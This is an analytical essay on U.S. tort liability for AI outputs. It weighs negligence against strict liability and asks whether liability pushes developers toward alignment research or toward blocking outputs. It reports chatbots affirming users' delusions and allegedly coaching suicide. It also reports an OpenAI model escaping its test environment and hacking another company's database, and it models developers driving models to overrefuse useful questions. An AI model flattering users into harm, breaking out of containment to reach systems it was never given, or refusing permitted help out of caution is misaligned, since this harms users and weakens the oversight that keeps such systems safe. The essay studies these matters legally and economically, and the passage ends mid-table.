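# Liability for AI outputs that developers cannot fully control, and its effect on research incentives

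## Liability rules and the limits of a developer's control

Liability rules for AI outputs determine who pays when something an AI system writes or does injures somebody. In the United States, judges make most of these rules case by case, and they developed them for people and manufactured goods long before chatbots existed. A chatbot's developer can do much to shape its behaviour but cannot guarantee it. This makes it hard to decide how much the developer should be liable for, and to predict whether the threat of liability will lead the developer to try to improve the model's behaviour or to keep the model away from anything that might end in a lawsuit.

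Suppose a man experiencing psychosis tells a chatbot that his mother is conspiring to kill him. The chatbot affirms this baseless belief, and he kills her. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, uses an example like this, and a suit that First County Bank filed against OpenAI in December 2025 makes similar allegations about ChatGPT. Suppose also that the developer had written a rule against affirming delusions, trained the model on examples of the rule, and found that the model nearly always followed it. If the mother's estate sues, should the developer be liable?

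### How a developer steers a model

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, as y = 3x + 1 turns 2 into 7. In ordinary software, a programmer chooses the 3 and the 1. A large language model contains billions of such numbers, called weights, which an automated process sets instead. The model converts the user's words into numbers, multiplies them through a long series of matrices of weights, and converts the result into a prediction of the next word. The people who run the automated process cannot tell by reading the weights what the model will write to, for example, a frightened man in the sixth week of a conversation, as they could by reading a conventional program.

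The developer first pretrains the model by having it predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the internet, and adjusting its weights slightly after each error. The pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text, including a conversation in which one friend confirms another's suspicion of a plot. People have such conversations online, and nothing in next-word prediction favours the saner reply.

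Most of the deliberate steering happens in the next stage, fine-tuning. The developer trains the model further on a smaller set of examples of good behaviour, then has it write many answers, has people or other models score them, and shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. This works, but the model learns from examples, and a delusion that unfolds over weeks may look like nothing in the training set. Scores can also mislead, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), otherwise hostile to these lawsuits, concedes that generative models have a bias towards telling users what they want to hear.

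Some developers also publish a written specification of how they want the model to behave, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The developer uses this document to write training examples and grade answers, but the software does not execute it as a set of instructions. A sentence forbidding the model to affirm delusions therefore records what the developer wanted, and the trained weights may or may not produce that behavior. Finally, filters are separate programs that read the user's message or the model's reply and can block it or replace it with a crisis line's number. A filter can stop a harmful reply from reaching the user, but it does not change the weights.

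All of this gives the developer a great deal of control, but at a large enough scale even rare failures matter. According to the plaintiffs' petition in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If each user had one conversation a week, and training had removed some dangerous behaviour from all but one conversation in a million (an invented rate), the behaviour would still occur in 700 conversations every week. Most would cause no harm, but a few might. Residual risk is the chance of harm that remains after every reasonable precaution now available has been taken.

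Plaintiffs rarely accept that residual risk caused their injuries. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) excerpts a complaint filed in San Francisco in April 2026, which alleges that OpenAI designed its GPT-4o model never to say no, and that the model fed the delusions of a man who went on to harass his former girlfriend. The coordination petition attributes the harm to heightened flattery, a persistent memory for intimate details and mannerisms that imitate empathy. If those allegations are right, the developer chose the behaviour, or at least chose what produced it. Developers' general lack of full control therefore does not settle any particular case. Someone still has to work out which failures the developer could have prevented and what that would have required.

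### Misuse, malfunction and the plausible mistake

Harmful outputs go wrong in different ways, and the difference matters for both law and engineering. In a case of misuse, the user wants to do harm and the model helps. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical criminal who uses a model to build a computer worm that he could not have built alone. In a real dispute over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, one plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI has replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Misuse is hard to prevent through training because the answer that helps an attacker is often identical to the one a student or a security engineer should get.

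In a malfunction, by contrast, the behaviour is plainly wrong, as in the opening case. Ramakrishnan suggests that a court might recognise a malfunction when the same conduct by a human would be a crime or an intentional wrong, when it violates society's clear expectations of safety, or when it contradicts what the developer intended. Malfunctions can also happen outside conversation. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked into another company's online database, which nobody had asked it to do.

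Some answers look competent but are wrong. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported that in October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o repeatedly misdiagnosed a man with a potentially fatal condition. Good doctors also make mistakes, so a wrong answer alone is weak evidence of carelessness. One would also want to know how often the model errs on such questions and what the patient would otherwise have relied on. But if no competent doctor could have written the schedule, the case starts to look like a malfunction.

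Parties to a lawsuit may disagree about whether a harmful output was a malfunction or the result of misuse. The family of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, says that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself, which would be a clear malfunction. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI blamed his own misuse of the platform. OpenAI also said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides are describing the same chat history. Training that mostly works can be expected to produce a model that recommends help a hundred times and then fails, and a jury cannot tell from the good replies whether more care would have prevented the bad ones.

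### What the estate would have to prove

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court will give the injured person a remedy. The usual remedy is damages, meaning money to compensate for the loss. Courts can add punitive damages, which punish and deter, when the defendant acted maliciously or with conscious disregard for the safety of others.

Under negligence, the default rule, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it by being less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and caused her injury through that breach. To judge breach, courts consider expert opinion, safety statutes and industry practice. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of care as a formula, under which a precaution is required if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm.

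Under negligence, victims bear the harm that remains after a developer has taken reasonable care. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot's tendency to affirm delusions causes expected harm of $10 million a year. A better testing programme would cost $3 million and reduce the harm to $4 million. Because it prevents $6 million of harm for $3 million, a developer that skips it is negligent. Overhauling training as well would cost another $5 million but prevent only $2 million more, so reasonable care does not require it. The careful developer therefore stops after the testing programme, and victims bear all of the remaining $4 million in expected harm each year.

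In the opening case, duty is easy to establish because the chatbot's failure led to a death. If the man had only given away his savings or suffered a breakdown, the claim might have failed at this first step, because negligence law protects against purely economic or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. Breach is harder to establish. Having trained against the behaviour helps the developer but does not clear it, since a reasonable developer might also have tested very long conversations, added a filter for signs of psychosis or delayed the release, and the estate loses if this developer did all of those things.

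The estate must also prove the breach from evidence that is mostly in the developer's files. Ramakrishnan proposes to ease this with a behavioural malfunction doctrine, under which conduct as clearly wrong as this chatbot's would itself count as evidence of the developer's fault. The jury could then find for the estate on the transcript alone. He models the rule partly on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. He expects that most plaintiffs with facts this bad would find proof of negligence anyway, so the rule would mainly make lawsuits cheaper and settlements better. The analogy is imperfect because a language model used by hundreds of millions of people will sometimes malfunction even if everybody was careful, whereas barrels seldom fall from windows without carelessness.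 The less a developer can prevent malfunctions, the weaker the inference from malfunction to fault. Ramakrishnan's milder version allows for this by letting the developer answer with evidence of its care, which the jury is free to believe.

The last issue is causation, which depends partly on whether the man would have killed his mother without the chatbot. His own violent act also came between the chatbot's words and her death. Courts usually excuse a defendant when a third person's intervening act was unforeseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues observe, in discussing misuse, that AI companies that publicly warn about a danger will find it difficult to call that danger unforeseeable later.

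Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?*, an essay that regards the spread of strict liability as a failure, gives the example of a neighbour whose dog slips through the fence and damages a car. The neighbour pays even if he built the fence well. Under this rule, the estate needs to prove only causation and injury, and the developer's training programme is irrelevant. Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, but they are reluctant to extend it to other activities.

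In the invented figures, strict liability shifts the remaining $4 million in losses from the victims to the developer. The developer still has no reason to buy the $5 million overhaul, because it would save only $2 million. But it now has a reason to look for a way to get the same improvement for less than $2 million, and an equally good reason to stop serving people who might be delusional, if it can identify them.

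Products liability, the law on harm from defective products, combines strict liability with elements of negligence. A manufacturing defect exists when a particular item departs from its intended design, such as a cracked bottle, and liability is strict. A design defect affects every item made to the design. Many courts now weigh the design's risks against a feasible alternative, a test close to negligence. Others ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or to disclose a foreseeable danger.

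Ramakrishnan thinks the chatbot's behaviour in the opening case was probably not a manufacturing defect, even though its own specification forbade it. One reason to agree is that every copy of the model has the same weights, so no copy departed from the design, and the specification was only a statement of aims. To show a design defect, the estate would have to name something the developer could feasibly have done differently, such as tuning the model to be less agreeable or limiting its memory. A test based on the consumer's expectations would serve the estate better, since nobody expects a chatbot to endorse a murderous delusion, although the mother was not the consumer. A warning would have done little for her for the same reason. The estate is also unlikely to obtain punitive damages from a developer that sincerely tried to prevent the behaviour, unless the developer knew its efforts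 were failing and carried on.

### Where American law stands

For now, negligence is the only one of these rules that clearly applies to AI developers. Products liability covers products, not services, and Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service.

The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a federal trial court in Florida issued in May 2025. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son, Sewell, killed himself after long exchanges with a character on the Character.AI app. Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as missing age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. She also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker, based on the allegation that the underlying model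 came from Google. That part of the ruling matters to any developer that licenses its models to others.

Goldman calls the line between the app and its expressions illusory, because one cannot discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. The opening case partly supports him. A series of sentences harmed the mother, and sentences look very much like expressions within the app, so her estate would have to recast its complaint as one about memory, tuning or missing safeguards. A developer guided by the ruling might well start with age checks and reporting buttons, which are easy to add and don't change the model.

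*Garcia* is weak authority. A judge who rules on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, other courts need not follow a trial judge, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court is likely to review the decision. Later rulings have mostly not addressed whether product law covers chatbots. In February 2026 a California judge coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI and halted all challenges to the pleadings until a trial judge could take over. OpenAI's filings there describe ChatGPT as a "software based service", a description that would be decisive if a court accepted it, according to National Law Review commentary from May 2026. In April a federal judge refused to pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, but the decision concerned overlap with the state cases and did not address the status of chatbots, according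 to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features, but SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* treats the extension of product law to such platforms as undecided.

Developers have two further defences, and both remain in dispute. One is the First Amendment, under which Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive its chatbot's output. Judge Conway allowed the company to invoke its users' rights but was not prepared to hold, "at this stage", that the output was speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) was among the immediate criticisms of her ruling. The same argument is now before a federal court in a suit by a woman widowed by the Florida State shooting, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In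 Shooting Suit* reported in October 2026.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for publishing what other people have written. It is less clear whether the law covers text that a company's own model generates. Stan (2026) wrote in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts had already rejected this defence for chatbots, but a National Law Review article from the month before listed it among the arguments that companies may still raise. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects claims about a system's design to survive more often than claims about the publication of other people's content.

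Two developments do disadvantage developers. A California statute now bars the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so incomplete control is not an excuse in itself, although a plaintiff who sues for negligence must still prove a lack of care. In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to sue Google over false accusations that its Bard chatbot allegedly made about him (Claims Journal, 2026). Because his claim is for defamation, which concerns words as such, he need not show that a chatbot is a product. More rulings will come soon. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that, with Florida's earlier suit, nine state courts were set to consider many of the same claims.

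A developer must decide how to respond to deluded users before all this is settled. It could try to find out why the model stopped behaving as trained during a long conversation, and change the model to prevent that. This is alignment research, which makes the model itself more likely to behave as intended. Or the developer could have the chatbot refuse to discuss mental illness or family quarrels, or close the accounts of users who seem unwell. Such output suppression reduces the developer's legal exposure without changing what makes the model misbehave. It may still prevent a death if the filter catches the right conversation, but it may also turn away thousands of people with ordinary questions about a difficult mother. The developer could even stop examining its chat logs, which would prevent no harm but would leave less evidence for a plaintiff's lawyer to find. Each of these responses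 can reduce the damages the developer pays. Whether it chooses one that reduces the cause of the harm or one that reduces only its exposure to claims depends partly on the liability rule and partly on what each response costs.

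## Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Courts could hold developers strictly liable without new legislation by ruling that developing or releasing advanced AI is an abnormally dangerous activity. A developer could then be liable for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued since 2024 that courts should do this for the most advanced models, but Ramakrishnan thinks it would be a mistake. They disagree about what the doctrine covers and whether negligence law can already deal with failures that nobody knows how to prevent.

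### From a flooded mine to the Restatements

John Rylands built a reservoir on his land, and the water broke through an abandoned shaft into Thomas Fletcher's coal mines. Rylands was not at fault, but in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords held him liable. English courts have since applied the case to people who bring something onto their land that would be dangerous if it escaped, if the use of the land is "non-natural". According to the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell's *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), courts have come to treat a use as non-natural mainly when it creates an unusually high risk, so an overflowing office bathroom does not qualify.

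In the United States, blasting is the standard example of an abnormally dangerous activity. A contractor who takes every recognised precaution can still occasionally send a rock through someone's roof. In such cases, American courts often follow the Restatements of Torts, which are non-binding summaries of the common law written by a private body of judges, lawyers and professors.

Section 520 of the Second Restatement (1977) lists six factors. A court asks whether the activity carries a high risk of harm, whether that harm is likely to be great, and whether reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. It also asks whether the activity is uncommon, whether it is out of place where the defendant carries it on, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. A plaintiff needs more than one factor but not all six. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) explains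 that most courts ask about reasonable care first. Judge Richard Posner explained why in a 1990 case about a tank car that leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago. If people can avoid the hazard by being careful, negligence works and "there is no need to switch to strict liability".

The Third Restatement (2010) has a shorter test, in section 20. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not "one of common usage". *Strict Liability*, a set of teaching notes from Lewis & Clark Law School, illustrates the test with a farmer who burns off his straw. Even with all reasonable precautions, such fires escape about one time in ten and do substantial damage to neighbouring property. The farmer seems to meet the first condition, but whether he meets the second depends on how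 many of his neighbours also burn straw.

A chatbot is harder to classify. If a dangerous behaviour still occurs in one conversation in a million, the risk in any single conversation is tiny, but over a year of service some serious harm may be close to certain. Whether a court finds the activity abnormally dangerous may depend on whether it defines that activity as a single conversation or as running the whole service.

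*Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines* (2009) points out that the Third Restatement no longer treats an activity's value as a direct factor. Under the Second Restatement, a developer could defend itself by showing how useful its chatbot is, but under the Third it would do better to show that chatbots are in common use. Henson reports that most courts still apply the Second. Neither version would help the man in the opening case if he had only given away his savings, because the doctrine covers physical harm to people and property.

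### What strict liability adds to due care

The economic argument for strict liability predates the debate about AI. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) compares how well the two rules reduce accident losses, and his survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) sets out the comparison in a few lines of algebra.

Suppose a developer spends x on care, and an accident causing a loss of L happens with probability p(x). More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar reduces the probability by less than the one before. The total cost to society is x + p(x)L, the spending on care plus the expected harm. The best level of care, x*, minimizes this sum.

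The invented chatbot figures used earlier fit this model if L is $100 million and the annual probability of an accident is 10% with no special care, 4% with the testing programme, and 2% with both the testing programme and the training overhaul.

| Spending on care, x | Probability, p(x) | Expected harm, p(x)L | Cost to society | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence |
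|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10m | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| $3m | 4% | $4m | $7m | $7m | $3m |
| $8m | 2% | $2m | $10m | $10m | $8m |

Under strict liability the developer's cost is the same as society's, so it spends $3 million. Under negligence, a court that knew these figures would set the standard of care at $3 million. A developer that spent less would have to pay for the harm, while one that spent $3 million would owe nothing and have no reason to spend more. Both rules therefore produce due care, but the developer pays $7 million under strict liability and only $3 million under negligence. The $4 million gap is the residual risk, p(x*)L.

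This result assumes a very well-informed court. Under strict liability, a judge needs to know only how much harm occurred. Under negligence, the judge must also know what the developer did and what it should have done, which means estimating how much each precaution would have reduced the risk. Even the developer may not know how many deaths another month of testing would prevent.

Some kinds of care also leave no evidence. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the mirror. He also describes a construction firm that keeps an old crane because a plaintiff would struggle to prove the need for a new one. Safety testing is probably similar. A court can confirm that a developer ran its tests, but it can hardly tell whether the staff followed up a strange result. A developer that must pay for the harm regardless of fault has a reason to follow up such results.

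Negligence law mostly does not regulate the activity level. Suppose the developer can offer its chatbot in several markets, each with the costs in the table, and that one of these markets would earn $5 million a year before those costs. The developer enters that market under negligence, because it pays only $3 million for care, but stays out under strict liability, because care and damages together cost $7 million. More generally, let z be the number of markets and b(z) the benefit from serving them. Social welfare is b(z) − z(x + p(x)L), so the developer should expand until the next market's benefit just covers x* + p(x*)L. Under negligence it expands too far, because it compares the benefit with x* alone.

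Here b(z) includes only the developer's gains. If users gain much more from the chatbot than they pay for it, the $5 million market may have been worth serving after all. The main objection to strict liability for AI is based on this external benefit.

The same reasoning applies to research, though the two rules reward some kinds equally. If researchers find a way to run the same testing programme for $1 million, the developer saves $2 million under either rule. The rules differ if researchers instead find a training method that lowers p at every level of care, from 10%, 4% and 2% to 8%, 1% and 0.5%. Spending $3 million on care is still best, but expected harm at that level falls from $4 million to $1 million. The method is worth $3 million a year to the developer under strict liability but nothing under negligence, because under negligence the developer was not paying for that harm.

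Research can even cost a developer money under negligence. Suppose its researchers invent a monitor that costs $2 million a year and, added to the original testing programme, cuts the probability of harm from 4% to 1%. The monitor prevents $3 million of expected harm, so reasonable care will require it once courts learn of it. The developer's costs under negligence then rise from $3 million to $5 million, whereas under strict liability they fall from $7 million to $6 million. Negligence therefore rewards research that makes the required care cheaper, but only strict liability reliably rewards research that makes that care more effective. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue similarly argues that, under certain conditions, liability without fault gives stronger incentives for safety innovation than negligence does. He would impose it through a federal compensation statute modelled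 on workers' compensation.

The table is only a rough guide, for two reasons. The formula does not distinguish between refusing requests and doing research, since both lower p. The model also assumes that a careful firm never loses a negligence suit. In practice, courts make mistakes and defendants settle, so a careful developer already pays for some of its residual risk under negligence, and the gap between the rules is smaller than $4 million.

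The basic model also assumes that only the injurer can reduce the risk and that the victim is a stranger. These assumptions fit the murdered mother, who never used the chatbot. They fit a user less well, because a user can check a medication schedule with a doctor and decide how much to rely on the chatbot. Under the Third Restatement, a careless plaintiff recovers less, which preserves the user's incentive to check. But a user who is careful each time can expect full compensation, and so has too little reason to use the chatbot less. Shavell concludes that the better rule depends on whether controlling the injurer's activity or the victim's is more important. On that view, the argument for strict liability is strongest when AI injures bystanders.

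### Failures that no known precaution prevents

Weil first made his proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). His online summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, identifies two gaps in current law. Plaintiffs must prove negligence, and punitive damages are hard to obtain. He would fill the first gap with strict liability and the second with larger punitive awards for what AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) calls "nearly catastrophic" disasters. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that strict liability should apply to frontier AI development as it does to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. A tiger's keeper, for example, must pay for injuries the tiger inflicts even if the cage was sound.

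In his 2024 paper, Weil thought it would be easy to show that training a frontier model is not a common activity, since very few companies can afford the computing power. He expected the main dispute to be over whether training or deploying such a model creates a highly significant risk even with reasonable care.

Weil's manuscript "Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms", dated July 2026, argues that negligence is the wrong standard for some AI accidents. As Ramakrishnan quotes it, the manuscript concerns failures caused by "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", meaning behaviours that arose in training without anybody designing them. In a negligence case, the court asks which additional precaution the defendant should have taken. If there was none, Weil says, "negligence doctrine has no purchase", because the court does not consider whether the defendant should have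 developed such a system at all.

If the developer in the opening case never tested conversations longer than an hour, the estate can point to the missing test, and ordinary negligence law applies. Weil is worried about a different version of the case, in which the developer took every precaution that anyone could reasonably ask for, but a combination of memory and flattery that nobody had seen before still produced the fatal replies. His argument is the same as Shavell's about activity levels, applied to releasing a model instead of driving another mile.

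It is unclear how many real accidents resemble the second version. The claim that current science cannot predict a behaviour is much weaker than the claim that it cannot prevent the resulting harm. A developer that cannot predict what its model will do in the sixth week of a conversation can still cap the length of conversations, watch for signs of distress or delay the model's public release by six months. A plaintiff's expert can propose any of these measures. Weil's gap is therefore limited to cases in which every such measure would have either failed or imposed burdens that outweighed its benefits. Such cases exist, but plaintiffs' lawyers will rarely concede that their own case is one of them.

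Henson makes unpredictability part of the legal test for abnormally dangerous activities. She starts with a program that hospitals use to select patients for extra care. A 2019 study found that the program passed over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it chose, because it predicted medical costs instead of medical need, and Black patients' care had historically cost less. Henson argues that three of the test's six factors point towards abnormal danger: the risk of harm is high, the harm is great, and reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

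Henson's example does not support the third of these very well. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed what the program predicted, the measured bias fell by 84%. That looks like a precaution, and a plaintiff suing for negligence could ask why the manufacturer had not taken it earlier. Henson treats the remaining 16% as unavoidable and calculates very roughly that it might harm almost four million Black patients a year. She gets this figure by taking 16% of all the Black patients whom such programs assess, which mistakes a share of the original bias for a share of the patients.

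Henson's better example comes from a study of medical imaging in which models learned to identify patients' race from X-rays and other scans, and the researchers could not work out how. If this ability led a cancer detector to make worse diagnoses for Black patients, even a careful designer might be astonished. In such cases, Henson would remove common usage and location from the six factors and add the "inability to foresee harms" despite reasonable care. A court that found this factor satisfied would not need to consider the others.

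This reverses part of the Third Restatement, which requires the risk to be foreseeable. The requirement makes economic sense up to a point, since nobody can take precautions against a danger they don't suspect. But a developer who can't foresee a particular failure may still know from experience that new models fail in surprising ways. That general knowledge is enough for it to set money aside, delay a release or pay people to look for surprises, so strict liability can influence what it does. If the developer has no such knowledge, the rule compensates victims but has no effect on research.

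### Release as a careless act

Ramakrishnan rejects Weil's description of negligence law. He thinks releasing a model despite a large residual risk can itself be a failure to take care, and that this describes the release more naturally than calling it too much of an otherwise careful activity. Even if a court called it an activity-level choice, he adds, negligence law sometimes covers such choices. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania said that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball hit out of the ground, Lord Reid said that cricket should not be played at all in a place where it cannot be played without creating a substantial risk.

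Courts refuse to second-guess some activities. For example, no judge would let a jury decide whether a truck driver should have taken the shorter, less scenic route to the shops. Ramakrishnan attributes this to social norms that permit people to drive for trivial reasons, and he sees no comparable norm that lets a company release a model that might encourage a child to kill himself. Jury instructions also don't mention care levels or activity levels. Jurors decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, and they could conclude that such a person would not have released the model.

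Ramakrishnan is right, and Weil's claim that negligence does not apply is too broad. But the cases that Ramakrishnan cites concern risks that are not worth taking. The Pennsylvania standard would be very hard to meet for a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use, mostly without harm. An estate might do better by challenging a narrower decision, such as releasing the chatbot to people with a known history of psychosis.

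Suppose, however, that the model brings its developer and users $1 billion in benefits and causes $100 million in expected harm, and that no available precaution is worth its cost. Releasing it is then reasonable, so victims recover nothing under negligence, and the developer has no financial reason to look for a way to reduce the harm. The Second Restatement was written with such cases in mind. It accepts that an activity may be socially justified but requires whoever carries it on to do so "at his peril", so that a blameless victim does not bear the cost of unavoidable harm. Ramakrishnan has shown that a developer can be held liable in negligence for an unreasonable release, but this does not answer Weil's argument about reasonable ones.

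Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer answered a complaint about dangerously misaligned behaviour by saying that it could not have predicted or prevented the behaviour. Each defendant said instead that it had taken reasonable precautions. In the Raine case, OpenAI answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health, and that the model had passed. Ramakrishnan thinks that a developer would invite punitive damages by arguing that the behaviour was beyond its control, since it would be admitting that it released a model it knew it could not make safe.

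This evidence weakens the idea that developers expect to escape liability by calling their models unpredictable. It is less informative about who bears the residual risk. There are few such cases so far, most have not reached trial, and California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously gives defendants there another reason to avoid similar arguments. More importantly, the victim recovers nothing if the jury accepts either that the developer took reasonable precautions or that nothing more could have been done.

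Weil and Ramakrishnan disagreed before these papers appeared. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) was a reply to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who had given tort law a supporting role until regulators could take over. Weil argued that liability deals directly with the central problem of frontier AI. To account for external benefits, he proposed subsidising the useful kinds of AI development and leaving strict liability in place. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from suppressing the particular answers that might get it sued. That reply addresses a drawback of strict liability, but it does not show that negligence would make anyone pay for harm from a reasonable release.

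### Whether the doctrine fits AI

Even a judge who accepted all of Weil's economic arguments might find that existing doctrine prevents holding AI developers strictly liable. Courts have generally refused to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. The Third Restatement gives the example of guns, where the danger comes from improper use and not from the sale. If a developer is like a gun shop or a dynamite factory, the doctrine does not apply to it.

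The comparison depends on how the developer supplies the model. A company that publishes a model's weights resembles a seller. With an ordinary chatbot, the company keeps the weights and generates every reply on computers it controls, so it looks more like a blasting contractor hired to set off the charge, although the customer decides what to ask for. When a developer runs a model for its own purposes, there is no sale. The OpenAI model that escaped from its testing environment in July 2026 and hacked into another company's database closely resembles *Rylands*, with the model in place of the water. A court would still have to decide whether damage to data counts as physical harm.

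Common usage is a more serious obstacle. Ramakrishnan notes that under the Third Restatement it rules out strict liability altogether, and he expects dangerous capabilities to spread. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that open-source Chinese models would have the hacking abilities of his company's newest system within a year and a half. Weil's point about computing power is only a partial answer, because it shows that few companies can *train* such models, and the Third Restatement does not simply count companies. Shavell explains that an activity can be common even when only one firm carries it on, if it is pervasive in the community, as a gas company's pipes are. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of weekly users looks pervasive. Courts have even classed operating a dam and displaying fireworks as common.

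Shavell thinks the condition should not exist. Suppose strict liability would usefully reduce the risk to neighbours from one person's dangerous activity in a town. If a hundred people take up the activity, each poses the same danger, but all become exempt because the activity is now common. He found no similar restriction in any other country and believes the advisers who drafted the first Restatement in 1938 invented it. Applied to AI, the condition would perversely reduce developers' exposure to liability as dangerous models multiplied.

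Henson would also drop the condition, partly because people often do not know when they are dealing with AI and so cannot have accepted its risks. She cites aviation as a common activity that remains subject to strict liability, since under the Second Restatement aircraft operators are liable for damage on the ground however careful they were. Shavell reports that courts usually apply negligence to such damage, so the precedent is weaker than it looks. A court that follows the Second Restatement can treat common usage as one of six factors and find that the others outweigh it. Under the Third Restatement, removing the condition would probably require legislation.

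A legislature would then have to specify what it was declaring abnormally dangerous. "AI" is far too broad, as Henson accepts, and *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) criticizes proposals to apply strict liability to all AI. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) favor different rules for different uses and harms. Strict liability could, for example, apply only to harm from certain capabilities, such as designing a new pathogen, and not to harm from useful ones, such as sending e-mail efficiently.

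Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw this line cleanly. He compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find flaws in simple code. They differ in how much danger they pose and how strong a justification their release needs, which a negligence court would consider anyway. The objection is fair but not decisive, because legislatures often draw rough lines for the sake of certainty, and California and New York already single out certain catastrophic risks in their frontier model laws. A developer that knew in advance which capabilities carried strict liability could decide how much to spend on controlling them.

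Such a rule would not help the estate in the opening case, because a chatbot needs no dangerous capability to agree with a frightened man's beliefs about his mother, and even the weakest one on the market can do it.

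## The choice between blocking outputs and improving the model

Supporters of strict liability generally expect it to make AI systems safer. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has drafted a model bill to impose it, and says in its summary that the bill would give developers "a powerful incentive to make their models safe before release". A developer that must pay for every injury will want fewer injuries. But it can achieve that either by improving the model's answers to risky questions or by having the model refuse them, and refusing is usually much cheaper.

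### A developer with two tools

A developer can quickly add a filter, or train the model to decline a topic, and its expected damages on that topic fall almost to nothing, but users lose every useful answer the model would have given there. Research into why the model gets such questions wrong costs more, takes longer and may fail, and if it succeeds, rivals can copy part of the result. Tort law also makes blocking attractive because it seldom holds anyone liable for declining to help, so a patient who comes to harm after a chatbot refuses to discuss her medicines will struggle to find anyone to sue.

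A simple mathematical model shows when a developer will block outputs and when it will improve the AI model. Let b be the developer's private benefit from answering a question, such as subscription revenue. Let e be the external benefit, much of which goes to users, and let h be the expected harm.

Suppose an answer brings the developer a benefit b, brings others a benefit e, and causes harm h. Society gains from the answer if b + e exceeds h. A strictly liable developer pays for h but never receives e, so it answers only if b exceeds h. When h lies between b and b + e, the developer overrefuses, meaning it refuses a question that it would have been better to answer.

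The following figures are invented. Users ask a certain question a million times a year, and each answer has b = $0.50, e = $2 and h = $1. A research programme costing $0.7 million a year would reduce h to $0.20, and for now the developer is certain that it would work. The table shows the annual result of each choice.

| Developer's choice | Society | Developer under negligence | Developer under strict liability | Developer under strict liability, if each refusal loses $1 of custom |
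|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$1.0m |
| Answer | $1.5m | $0.5m | −$0.5m | −$0.5m |
| Answer, with research | $1.6m | −$0.2m | −$0.4m | −$0.4m |

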